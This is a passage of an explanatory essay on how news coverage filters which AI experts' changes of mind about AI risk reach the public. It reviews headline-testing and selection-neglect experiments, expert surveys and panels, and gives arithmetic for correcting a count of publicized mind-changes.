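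An expert who becomes calmer is often in the position of those later studies, because he is saying that a warning readers have already heard was too strong. But newspapers did report that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his dates later. He was withdrawing his own famous prediction, whereas a different and less famous team usually refutes a medical finding. The medical result is probably a better guide to how newspapers treat an unknown researcher who becomes more hopeful.

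Nieman Lab describes a study by Poljak in which politicians who went negative during parliamentary question time were about 60% more likely to appear on the evening news than colleagues who didn't, a publicity ratio of 1.6. In the same study, politicians who got onto the news this way were more likely to go negative again.

If AI experts respond to attention in the same way, the filter would affect what they say as well as who gets heard. If reporters call an expert with mixed feelings only after she gives a warning, she may start to lead with warnings, and her statements would become more alarming even though her estimate of the risk hadn't changed.

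Even within the same newspapers and the same research project, these ratios run from about 1.3 for studies on lifestyle to about 11 for studies on factors such as genes. They show that the ratio can be large and can vary greatly by subject, so none of them can stand in for the ratio in AI.

### What a study of AI experts would need

A matching study of AI experts would begin with a list compiled without regard to fame, such as everyone who published at the main machine-learning conferences in a given year. The researchers would also include safety staff at AI companies, many of whom publish little. They would ask everyone the same question about catastrophe twice, perhaps two years apart, and keep the answers confidential so that nobody had to announce a change of mind for it to be counted.

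Researchers would then have one group who had become more worried and another who had become calmer. They would search the same news archive in the same way for each person and check whether any article reported the change, counting each person once however many articles there were. Each group's publicity rate is the share of its members whose change was reported. It would help to record who resigned, who wrote a blog post and who was already famous, since these also affect coverage.

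The list would have to be long. At the invented rates of 6% for worried experts and 0.5% for calm ones, researchers with 100 people in each group might find six worried experts in the news and one calm one. A press with no preference would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so the result wouldn't be convincing. With 400 in each group, they would expect about 24 against 2, a split that would almost never happen by chance. If one expert in ten moves in each direction, getting groups of that size takes a list of 4,000 people who answer both times. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 people who answered once.

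In an easier version, researchers could list every clear change of mind in personal blogs, forums and resignation letters, then check which ones the press covered. This would show how outlets choose among the experts who speak up, but it would miss differences in who speaks up at all. Experts who become less worried may be less likely to say so.

None of the studies of AI coverage described here does either of these things. A lesser-known study may, but until one turns up, any figure for the publicity ratio of AI experts is an assumption.

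Journalists could also reduce the problem themselves. *Newsworthiness Bias*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, points out that a critic can write about a disappointing film because people have already heard of it, but nobody writes about a boring scientific paper. The blogger once proposed a monthly column about a paper picked at random, but it never ran, and he says he understands why. The AI equivalent would be to pick a researcher at random, ask whether they had changed their mind about AI risk, and print the answer even if it was no.

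## Experiments on which headlines win and on how readers treat selected evidence

A columnist who chose researchers at random would often have to report that their views hadn't changed, and few people would click on that. Perhaps outlets prefer worried experts simply because readers do. Published articles can't show whether this is true, because readers can only choose from what editors have already picked. But an experimenter can show different people different headlines for the same story and count the clicks.

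In other experiments, many people made no allowance at all for a lopsided selection of evidence, even when they knew exactly how someone had chosen it. The selection would do little harm if readers allowed for it.

### What a negative word is worth

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became one of the world's fastest-growing media companies partly by testing headlines on its visitors. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and recorded the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The researchers used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline.

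In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. On average, 10,000 displays of a headline brought 139 clicks, so one more negative word would raise that to about 142.

There are good reasons to trust this result. Robertson and colleagues settled their hypotheses and methods using a smaller part of the data and received the rest only after a journal had accepted their plan. Analyses with two other dictionaries produced similar results. Upworthy also promoted itself as a positive outlet, so its visitors hadn't come looking for negative news.

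However, the site randomized only which headline each visitor saw, not the words in the headlines. One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl's answer to a question about cartoons. The most successful said that her choice "crushed" the writer and had a click rate of 1.10%. The least successful called her answer "troubling" and had a click rate of 0.66%. Each has one negative word, so something else about the wording mattered far more. If headlines with negative words also tend to be more mysterious, some of the 2.3% may be due to the mystery.

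The dictionary also misclassifies some words. It counted "kind" as positive in a headline that called a question "kind of important". Random mistakes like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the true effect of negativity could be somewhat larger.

Robertson and colleagues also counted words linked to particular emotions, and found that sad words brought more clicks and joyful words fewer. The result that matters most for AI is that headlines with more fearful words got slightly fewer clicks, although the researchers had expected more. Warnings of extinction are among the most frightening kinds of news, but the Upworthy tests give no reason to think that fear wins them clicks.

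Fear may still help a warning spread. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, which is public, than when they decide what to click, which is private. If so, fear could have helped Jacob Coxon's thread spread on X while slightly reducing clicks on a newspaper article about it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern its title describes and notes that such a pattern would give journalists a reason to produce more negative articles.

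Some evidence points the other way. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study based on thousands of headline experiments, cites earlier research showing that people tend to use positive language and that positive feeling is more common than negative on Twitter. It also cites research showing that people remember bad events more strongly than good ones. Both can be true, because people may like to write positive things but still stop to read negative ones. Upworthy's own headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%), although negative words drew more clicks. So even a site that tested its headlines this heavily didn't give visitors only what they clicked on most.

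Researchers can measure interest through bodily reactions as well as clicks. In 2019 Soroka, Fournier and Nir published measurements of viewers' bodily reactions to television news in 17 countries. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article about social psychology's view of human nature, says that stronger physiological responses to negative news hold across countries. This makes it less likely that the preference for negative news is limited to visitors to one American website.

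An average reaction can hide large differences between people, though. If 60 of 100 viewers react more to bad news and 40 react more to good news, the average will probably lean toward bad news, but an outlet could still support itself by serving the 40. The Upworthy data can't show how divided its visitors were, because they contain only totals for each headline. A bodily reaction is also very different from a decision to read or share an article.

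### From clicks to coverage

Turning the click figures into a publicity ratio requires an assumption about how clicks affect coverage. Suppose a headline about a newly worried expert has three negative words, a headline about a newly calm one has three positive words, and the two are otherwise alike. By the Upworthy estimates, the headline about the worried expert would get about 10% more clicks. If outlets covered experts in proportion to the clicks they attract, the publicity ratio would be 1.1. Doubling the clicks would take about 30 extra negative words, twice as many as the whole headline contains.

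But editors don't hand out coverage in proportion to clicks. An editor with room for one story will choose the one she expects to get more clicks. If she always recognizes the worried expert's 10% advantage, that expert gets the space every time. Another editor might ignore such a small difference. The same preference among readers could therefore produce an enormous gap in publicity or almost none, depending on how editors respond to it.

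Negative words in a headline are also a poor guide to whether the news is bad. When Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later, the Guardian's headline still contained the words "destruction of humanity". A headline about an expert who has become less afraid usually has to mention what he feared, so it may contain as many negative words as one about an expert who has become more afraid.

None of the experiments described here varied the direction of an AI expert's shift while keeping the rest of the headline fixed. It would be easy to design a test that shows half the visitors "AI scientist raises estimate of extinction risk from 10% to 20%" and the other half "AI scientist lowers estimate of extinction risk from 20% to 10%". The words are almost identical, so a difference in clicks would come from the direction. The experimenter would need to repeat this with several scientists and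 pairs of numbers, in case one was unusual.

A site with Upworthy's average click rate would have to show each version of a headline more than 100,000 times to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference. Upworthy showed each headline about 3,800 times on average. Even a clear result would show only which headlines readers click on. The test would also leave out calm experts who never announced their change of mind, because there would be no headlines about them.

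### Four numbers on a screen

An observer who hears mostly from worried experts can still reach a sensible view if she takes into account how she came to hear from them. Selection neglect means treating the evidence one happens to see as if it were a random sample. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied it with a task that readers can easily try themselves.

A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and repeats are possible. You have to estimate the average of all six. You see one of them, 130, and guess that the average is above 100. An information source then shows you all the remaining numbers above 100. If there are fewer than three, it adds randomly chosen numbers below 100 until you have seen three more. It shows you 130, 150 and 70, and two numbers stay hidden. What is your estimate?

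The best estimate of the six numbers' average is about 103, though it is tempting to answer 120, the average of the four visible numbers. The source would have shown you any other number above 100, so each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90. These are equally likely and average 70. Adding two 70s to the visible numbers gives a total of 620, which is about 103 per number.

Enke paid participants at a laboratory in Bonn according to their accuracy, and they had to answer questions about the rules correctly before starting. The median answer to this task was 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median answer was 103, so the arithmetic wasn't the difficulty.

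To compare answers across tasks, Enke treated each one as a mixture of the right answer and the tempting one:

answer = (1 − neglect) × correct estimate + neglect × average of the visible numbers

A neglect of 0 means that someone corrects fully, and a neglect of 1 means that someone ignores the hidden numbers. An answer of 110 in the task above gives a neglect of 0.4. Neglect averaged about 0.5 over all eight tasks.

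On average, people corrected about halfway, but few of them did so consistently. Just over half of the participants used a method steady enough to identify, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely. If newspaper readers are similar, a lopsided month of AI news will leave some almost unaffected and mislead others by the full amount.

Most of the people who made the mistake knew enough to avoid it. When Enke asked participants for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. In another version of the task, the computer chose the hidden numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. The best estimate counted each hidden number as 100, the average of all possible numbers, but many people still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Enke concludes that many participants never thought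 of the hidden numbers.

A reader of AI news could make the same mistake. She may know that a researcher who quietly becomes more hopeful won't make the front page, but that won't help her if she doesn't think of it while reading about Coxon.

### What helped

If people forget what is missing, a reminder should help. Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen, telling participants to pay attention to the numbers the source didn't show them. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10. The mean fell less, from 0.50 to 0.30, so some people still went badly wrong despite the hint. In the task above, that change in the mean would move an estimate from about 112 to 108, when the right answer is 103.

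Simpler problems helped too. In two versions of the task, participants who guessed high could be certain that any hidden number was a 70. The high numbers were all 130 in the easier version, and awkward values such as 104, 128 and 148 in the harder one. Correcting for the hidden numbers was equally easy in both, but people neglected them more when the visible ones were harder to add up, apparently because the sums had used up their attention. An article full of technical detail about an AI system might have a similar effect, because readers struggling to follow the argument have less attention left for the experts the article leaves out.

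Participants who first did six extra tasks, and learned the true average after each one, still neglected the hidden numbers about as much as everyone else. One reason may be that it's hard to tell from a single true average whether an estimate was sound. In the task above, the true average was 96.67 because both hidden numbers happened to be 50, so even the best possible estimate was wrong. Someone who is told only that her estimate was too high can blame bad luck. In earlier, similar experiments, Enke let participants see two other people's answers before giving a final answer, and they mostly stuck with their own.

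### Hearing from one lawyer

News about an expert's change of mind usually includes the expert's arguments. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) examines what happens when people hear one side's arguments and know that there is another side.

One of their cases concerned a union representative who visited a drug store to talk to its employees. When a manager told him to stop speaking to them on the shop floor, he refused, and the police took him away in handcuffs. He sued for false arrest. All participants read these facts. Some then read only his side's arguments, some only the store's, and some both. Neither side's arguments contained new facts. Participants then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would rule in his favor. They were told repeatedly that these 20 had more information.

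People still leaned toward the side they had heard. In this case and one other, the effect was larger when actors playing lawyers delivered the arguments on video. Participants who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted an average of 12.6 votes out of 20 for the plaintiff, those who saw only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who saw both predicted 9.9.

People who had heard one side were also more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked participants for a range that would contain the true number of votes nine times out of ten. In the written experiment, people with both sides gave ranges about 11.1 votes wide, and people with one side gave ranges of 10.4. The difference is small, but people missing half the arguments should have given wider ranges, not narrower ones. A single lawyer's story is coherent, and people seem to take this as a sign that they understand the case.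 When Brenner and colleagues asked another group directly, 60% said they would be more confident after seeing both sides.

The bias was strongest where both sides had persuasive arguments and the vote was close, and small where nearly everyone who knew both sides agreed. AI risk looks more like a close case, at least among people who have studied it, so hearing only from Coxon, or only from Jan Leike, could mislead a reader badly.

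One extra question removed more than half of the bias. Before predicting the vote, some participants rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had read. The predictions of plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 with it. On average, people expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had seen. So they had hardly thought about the other side until asked, rather than having dismissed it.

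After an alarming interview, a reader can likewise ask herself how good a case a hopeful safety researcher would probably make. She doesn't need to have read Leike's essay, although her answer will be rougher than the students' because they knew all the facts of the lawsuit and she may know very little about AI.

### When silence means something

In both of these experiments, the experimenter held back the missing evidence. Sometimes the person who has the information decides whether to reveal it. Suppose a seller knows her product's quality score, which runs from 1 to 5. She can reveal the score or stay silent, but she can't lie. If it is a 5, she will reveal it. Buyers can then work out that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 does better to reveal hers as well. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and a 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing their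 score. If everyone thinks this through, buyers should assume that a silent seller has a 1.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player, the sender, could reveal information to another, the receiver, or withhold it. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who kept quiet were, on average, right about how receivers would respond, and they withheld bad news because they expected it to work.

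The mention of feedback is interesting because practice didn't help in Bonn. People may find it easier to notice that silence keeps leading to bad results than to notice that their estimates are a little too high. A newspaper reader gets no such feedback, because nobody tells her later what the unquoted experts thought.

This game fits an AI company that publishes its flattering safety tests and withholds the rest, and readers should be suspicious of that silence. It doesn't fit a researcher who has become less worried about AI and said nothing, because he probably isn't hiding anything. Perhaps no reporter called, or he didn't think anyone would care.

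Selection neglect can also make people too optimistic. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in a game where people decided whether to invest after learning from other people's results. Investments that others turn down leave no results, so the investments people can see look better than investments in general. The error was larger when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because they were better at avoiding bad investments, and smaller when people's information was more alike. Someone who follows AI only through company announcements could become too optimistic in the same way.

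### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments show that people can neglect selection even under nearly ideal conditions, but we can't infer from them how many newspaper readers do so. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers, how many were hidden and exactly why. Someone reading about AI doesn't know how many experts have changed their minds, and no outlet publishes a rule for which ones it will cover. The source in the experiment also showed people the numbers that agreed with their first guess, which is more like a social media feed than a newspaper whose editors look for surprises.

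The hidden evidence differs too, which matters to anyone applying the hint. In the number task, a person who guessed high was missing only low numbers, but the experts a reader never hears about include some who became more worried and many who didn't change their minds. In the invented case of 100 experts who became more worried and 100 who became calmer, the reader hears about six of the first group and hardly any of the second. If we add 800 experts who didn't change their minds, those she doesn't hear about include about 94 who became more worried, 99 or 100 who became calmer and all 800 who didn't change.

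If she remembers the missing experts but assumes they are all secret optimists, she will make a different mistake. In this example, the missing experts are almost evenly balanced, and four out of five haven't changed their minds.

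## Surveys, panels and interviews that do not depend on publicity

The most direct way to learn about experts who never make the news is to ask them. If researchers make a list of experts and send everyone on it the same questions, someone who has quietly stopped worrying counts as much as someone who resigned in alarm, whether or not the press covered either of them.

Most surveys sample different people each time, though, so they show only how the group's answers have changed. Suppose 50 experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another 50 put it at 30%. Over the next year, 20 people from each group switch to the other group's number. The average is 20% both times, and each number still has 50 supporters, but 40 people have changed their minds. Only a panel survey, in which the same people answer each time, would reveal those changes.

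### The same people, asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a panel, called LEAP, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Its first three surveys included 339 experts (119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists) and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute sends out a survey about once a month and pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

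In spring 2026, LEAP asked again how much AI would affect human society by 2040, a question from its first survey. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the two answers from each of 264 experts and superforecasters. Over nine months, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% changed it by one level or less.

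That means about 40 people moved up and 29 moved down. The experts' average rose by only 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, so anyone who saw just the average would have assumed that hardly anybody had moved.

Even 40 to 29 may understate the imbalance. People who answer a hard question twice, nine months apart, often give different answers without having changed their minds, which adds to both the rises and the falls. If inconsistent answers accounted for 20 of each (an invented figure), the real changes would be 20 up and 9 down, more than two to one.

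None of this shows whether the experts are concerned or optimistic. An expert who now expects AI to matter as much as electricity may be thinking of cured diseases or of a catastrophe. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

The article matches people's old answers with their new ones only on the subject of impact, despite its title. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The definition is demanding, since the system must do better than about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. Later surveys can be compared with these answers, but the answers don't show who had changed their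 mind by spring 2026.

In late spring 2026 the institute also asked LEAP participants for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. If the institute asks the same people again, it can count how many raised their estimate and how many lowered it. Because the spring answers came before that summer's attack on Hugging Face, it would also learn whether the attack changed many minds.

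An earlier panel followed only 49 people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, wrote to all of them again in 2019, received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts with their earlier ones. The date by which this group saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

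The panel result still differs from what a pair of ordinary surveys would have shown. Zhang and colleagues also questioned 289 researchers, most of them new to the study, using a slightly different definition. Their date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 group when recalculated in the same way. The two large samples therefore suggest that opinion hardly changed, while the people asked twice gave a date 14 years later the second time. There were only 49 of them, so this could be chance.

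Zhang and colleagues also asked about danger, and the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But that figure combines the people they recontacted with new respondents. We also can't tell from a group's forecast date or median how many of its members moved in each direction.

In 2022 AI Impacts again invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them their old questions. Its surveys therefore include some repeat respondents, although the results that newspapers quote pool everyone. A member of Zhang's team confirmed in the discussion under *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that the repeat respondents in 2019 had seen exactly the same wording as in 2016. Someone with access to the matched answers could count the shifts, but would find few, mostly from before ChatGPT.

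The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk followed people over a shorter period. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, says that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in four stages over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and argue persuasively. They could revise their forecasts after debating them, so the records should show whose forecasts changed and in which direction.

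The tournament's forecasters failed to converge, even after exchanging millions of words. Individuals may still have changed their minds, because a steady gap between people's opinions can hide individual movement just as a steady average can. But any shift in the tournament was a response to other forecasters' arguments, so it doesn't show how experts reacted to later models or to the incidents of 2026.

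*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can reconsider after seeing how the others replied. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of these had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual.

This sounds much more alarming than any survey about extinction, but the examples of catastrophe include financial losses of more than $100 billion. Even with the individual answers from each round, a reader would mostly learn how experts respond to one another during a study.

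### Earlier dates and a doubled median

AI Impacts has the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or, in the later surveys, in a leading journal. The most recent took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. The table gives the years by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

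| Survey | Respondents | 50% date | Median chance of a terrible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% ("extremely bad"); 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

The forecast dates have come much closer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, says that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. But eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between 2016 and 2024. A researcher who forecast 2061 in both years would have a shorter wait without having changed her mind. The forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier, which is still a lot.

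The date also depends heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. It's hard to see how both could be right, since machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job. But both dates have moved earlier over successive surveys. The date for occupations was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Readers can put more trust in this shift than in any single year.

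Researchers' answers about danger have been much steadier than their answers about timing. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date moved 12 years earlier, but the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the median was also 5% in 2016.

The latest survey does suggest more concern. The median answer to the question about extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people choose 10%. The average, which is less sensitive to this, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

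In 2024, 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10% when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, according to Portfolio. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would probably have been 5% again. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, so it rose by no more than about 13 percentage points, and possibly by very little.

Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many people moved in each direction. It would only give the difference between them:

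change in the share at or above 10% = share who rose to 10% or more − share who fell below 10%

A rise of 5 points could mean that 5% of researchers became more worried and nobody became calmer, or that 30% became more worried and 25% became calmer. The formula also works only if the same people answered both times. New researchers join the field every year, and if they are more worried than the people who leave, the share will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

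The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full set of anonymized responses, so anyone can look at individual answers. These show how widely researchers disagree, but without names, nobody outside AI Impacts can link a person's 2023 answer to one from another year.

AI Impacts might be able to build a panel from its own surveys. In both 2023 and 2024, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in one of the same six venues. Many researchers publish every year, so some people were probably contacted both times. If AI Impacts kept a record of who replied, it could look for people who answered both surveys. Even a few hundred would make a far larger panel than the 49 people Zhang and colleagues matched.

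The delay in publication could also mislead readers. The 10% median reached the press in September and October 2026, at the height of the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported it alongside new warnings from people at AI companies. The article gives the survey's date, but someone who skims could easily take the number for a reaction to that summer's incidents, even though the researchers had answered 21 months before Coxon resigned.

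One small survey came after his resignation. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. That share is no higher than the 51% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which is surprising after a month of frightening news.

The Cybernews survey isn't good evidence that worry hadn't grown. The questions were different, and a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 points. Cybernews also asked each researcher only once, so the survey can't show who had changed their mind since August.

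### Who counts and who replies

A survey does not depend on editors' judgment, but its organizers still choose whom to invite, and the people invited choose whether to answer. In 2024, AI Impacts received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The rate had been 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on LEAP's recruitment lists (7%) completed a survey.

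Low response rates matter if worried people are more willing to reply. Suppose that 40% of all AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that 12% of these worried researchers answer the survey but only 8% of the others do. Out of 1,000 researchers, 48 worried ones and 48 others will reply. Half of the respondents will be worried, compared with 40% of all researchers, and it will be impossible to detect the error from the survey results alone.

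In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think this problem is small. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they got to the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

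This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%. But it also means that many of the numbers come from people who had barely considered the question. If one of them says 5% one year and 10% the next, without having thought about it in between, that probably shouldn't count as a change of mind. A panel survey could ask people how sure they are, or why their answer differs from last time. LEAP already asks its members to explain their forecasts in writing.

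Grace also found that women were only about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and that they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate slightly lowers the survey's overall estimate. In an informal poll she describes as tiny, about 10% of the people who hadn't responded seemed to have made that choice because of their opinions.

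When measuring change, a constant bias does less harm than a shifting one. If worried researchers are always somewhat more likely to reply, each survey will overstate the level of worry, but the trend may still be roughly right. The trend is less reliable if the bias changes with the news. After Coxon's thread, a worried researcher might have been more willing than before to fill in a survey about AI. The next survey would then show more worry even if nobody's opinion had changed, and publicity would still have some influence on the results.

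A panel reduces this problem because its members have already joined, but they can still leave. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4%. The institute compared the forecasts of the 264 people who answered both the first and eighth surveys, and nobody knows how the others' views developed.

Murphy and colleagues also found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of the people invited. Giving those respondents' answers less weight hardly changed the results. That is reassuring about the first three surveys, which covered matters such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI at work, but less so about questions of catastrophe, where ties to the movement probably make the most difference.

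Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who responded. AI Impacts probably underrepresents them too, because it finds people through published papers and these companies have been publishing less. Yet most of the famous warnings have come from current or former employees of these companies. A finding that academics haven't become more worried therefore doesn't show that the insiders in the news are unusual, because their colleagues may have become more worried too.

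How a survey defines an expert could matter in the same way. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish technical papers, while LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists, who know more about how societies adapt but less about how models work. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, but the questions were again about progress and adoption rather than danger.

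### Interviews and forum threads

Safety researchers are a small part of any large survey, so it helps to ask them separately. *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organization FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found less agreement than expected. Seven researchers accepted to some degree the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have discussed it, so they shouldn't be counted as accepting or rejecting it.

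The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority, the variety of their views and how easy they were to reach. Fame therefore played some role, but nobody needed a dramatic story to be included. All of them took the danger from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where some of the field's most pessimistic researchers work, although several interviewees criticized it.

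These interviews are useful as a baseline, but they can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because each person answered once and the standard questions didn't ask what they used to think. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Ajeya Cotra, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner all took part, years before some of them made news with their hopes or fears about AI. Asking all 17 participants the same questions again would create a small panel whose members were chosen before anyone knew how their views would change.

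Palisade Research published a very different set of interviews after Coxon resigned. It filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of the videos when SMARTmania wrote about them. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that mainly people with something to say agreed and that safety staff are overrepresented. Several interviewees spoke openly about human extinction. The videos add to what the public knows about these people's views, but they were made for the public, so they are as selective as the news.

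Users of online forums have asked about changes of mind more directly. In one thread, people interested in AI safety described how their views had changed during 2023. One participant's p(doom) had fallen from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously. Another reported a moderate fall for a similar reason, and was also relieved that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now shared the field's concerns. The two scientists' shift toward concern therefore made at least one person more hopeful, because it suggested that somebody might act.

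The same two people show how hard it can be to classify a change of mind as more or less worry. The first had become less worried about misaligned AI over the next five years but more worried about people misusing it. The second expected powerful AI sooner and had grown more afraid of bioterrorism and cyberattacks, yet had a lower p(doom) overall. A survey would count the second person as worried if it asked only about dates, but as calm if it asked only about p(doom).

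Participants in a later thread were asked what had lowered their p(doom) in 2024. One had come to think that human values are simpler than they look, and that developers can do a lot for alignment by choosing training data carefully. Such answers are worth reading for their reasons, but they can't show how many people became more worried for each one who became less worried, because the question was only about decreases.

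The 2023 thread invited answers in both directions, but it isn't a fair sample either. Most people join a safety forum because AI already worries them. Someone who starts with a p(doom) of 30% has much more room to come down than someone who starts at 1%, who has little reason to visit. People who had become much calmer may also have stopped visiting before anyone asked.

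## How to correct a count of publicized mind-changes

Surveys can find the experts who never make the news, but researchers don't run them often enough to keep up with a season like autumn 2026. Most readers will keep judging by the cases they hear about. They can correct for selection with simple arithmetic if they can estimate how likely each kind of mind-change is to make the news. Nobody has measured these publicity rates for AI experts, so the rates in the AI examples here are invented.

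### From publicized cases to real ones

Suppose an observer hears over a year of 12 experts who became more concerned and 3 who became more optimistic. She has checked that all 15 really changed their minds and has counted each person once.

On average, the number of cases that reach her is the true number multiplied by the publicity rate. She can therefore work backwards by dividing:

estimated true number = publicized number ÷ publicity rate

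If she hears of 30% of shifts toward concern (q_C = 0.30) and 5% of shifts toward optimism (q_O = 0.05), the 12 worried experts she heard of represent 12 ÷ 0.30 = 40, and the 3 calm ones represent 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. At those rates, an estimated 60 of the 100 experts who changed their minds became calmer, even though she heard of four times as many worried experts as calm ones.

Dividing one estimate by the other gives the basic correction:

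estimated true ratio = observed ratio × (q_O ÷ q_C)

Here that is 4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.30), or about 0.67, which means two worried experts for every three calm ones. If both rates were twice as high, she would estimate 20 and 30 instead of 40 and 60, but the ratio would be the same. To learn which way most experts moved, she needs only the publicity ratio, q_C ÷ q_O, which is 6 here.

The table shows how the answer changes with the publicity ratio when she has heard of 12 and 3.

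| Publicity ratio | Worried experts per calm one | Share of all shifts that are toward concern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 89% |
| 1 (no filter) | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 29% |

The majority reverses once the ratio passes 4, the break-even ratio, which is 12 ÷ 3. She can calculate this without knowing anything about the press.

Medical statisticians use the same idea. In *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) weight each published study in inverse proportion to its chance of being published. They then calculate how many times more likely positive, statistically significant results would have to be to get published than other results before selection could explain away a finding. If that ratio is 30, the finding is fairly robust to publication bias, but if it is 1.5, a mild preference among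 journals could have produced it.

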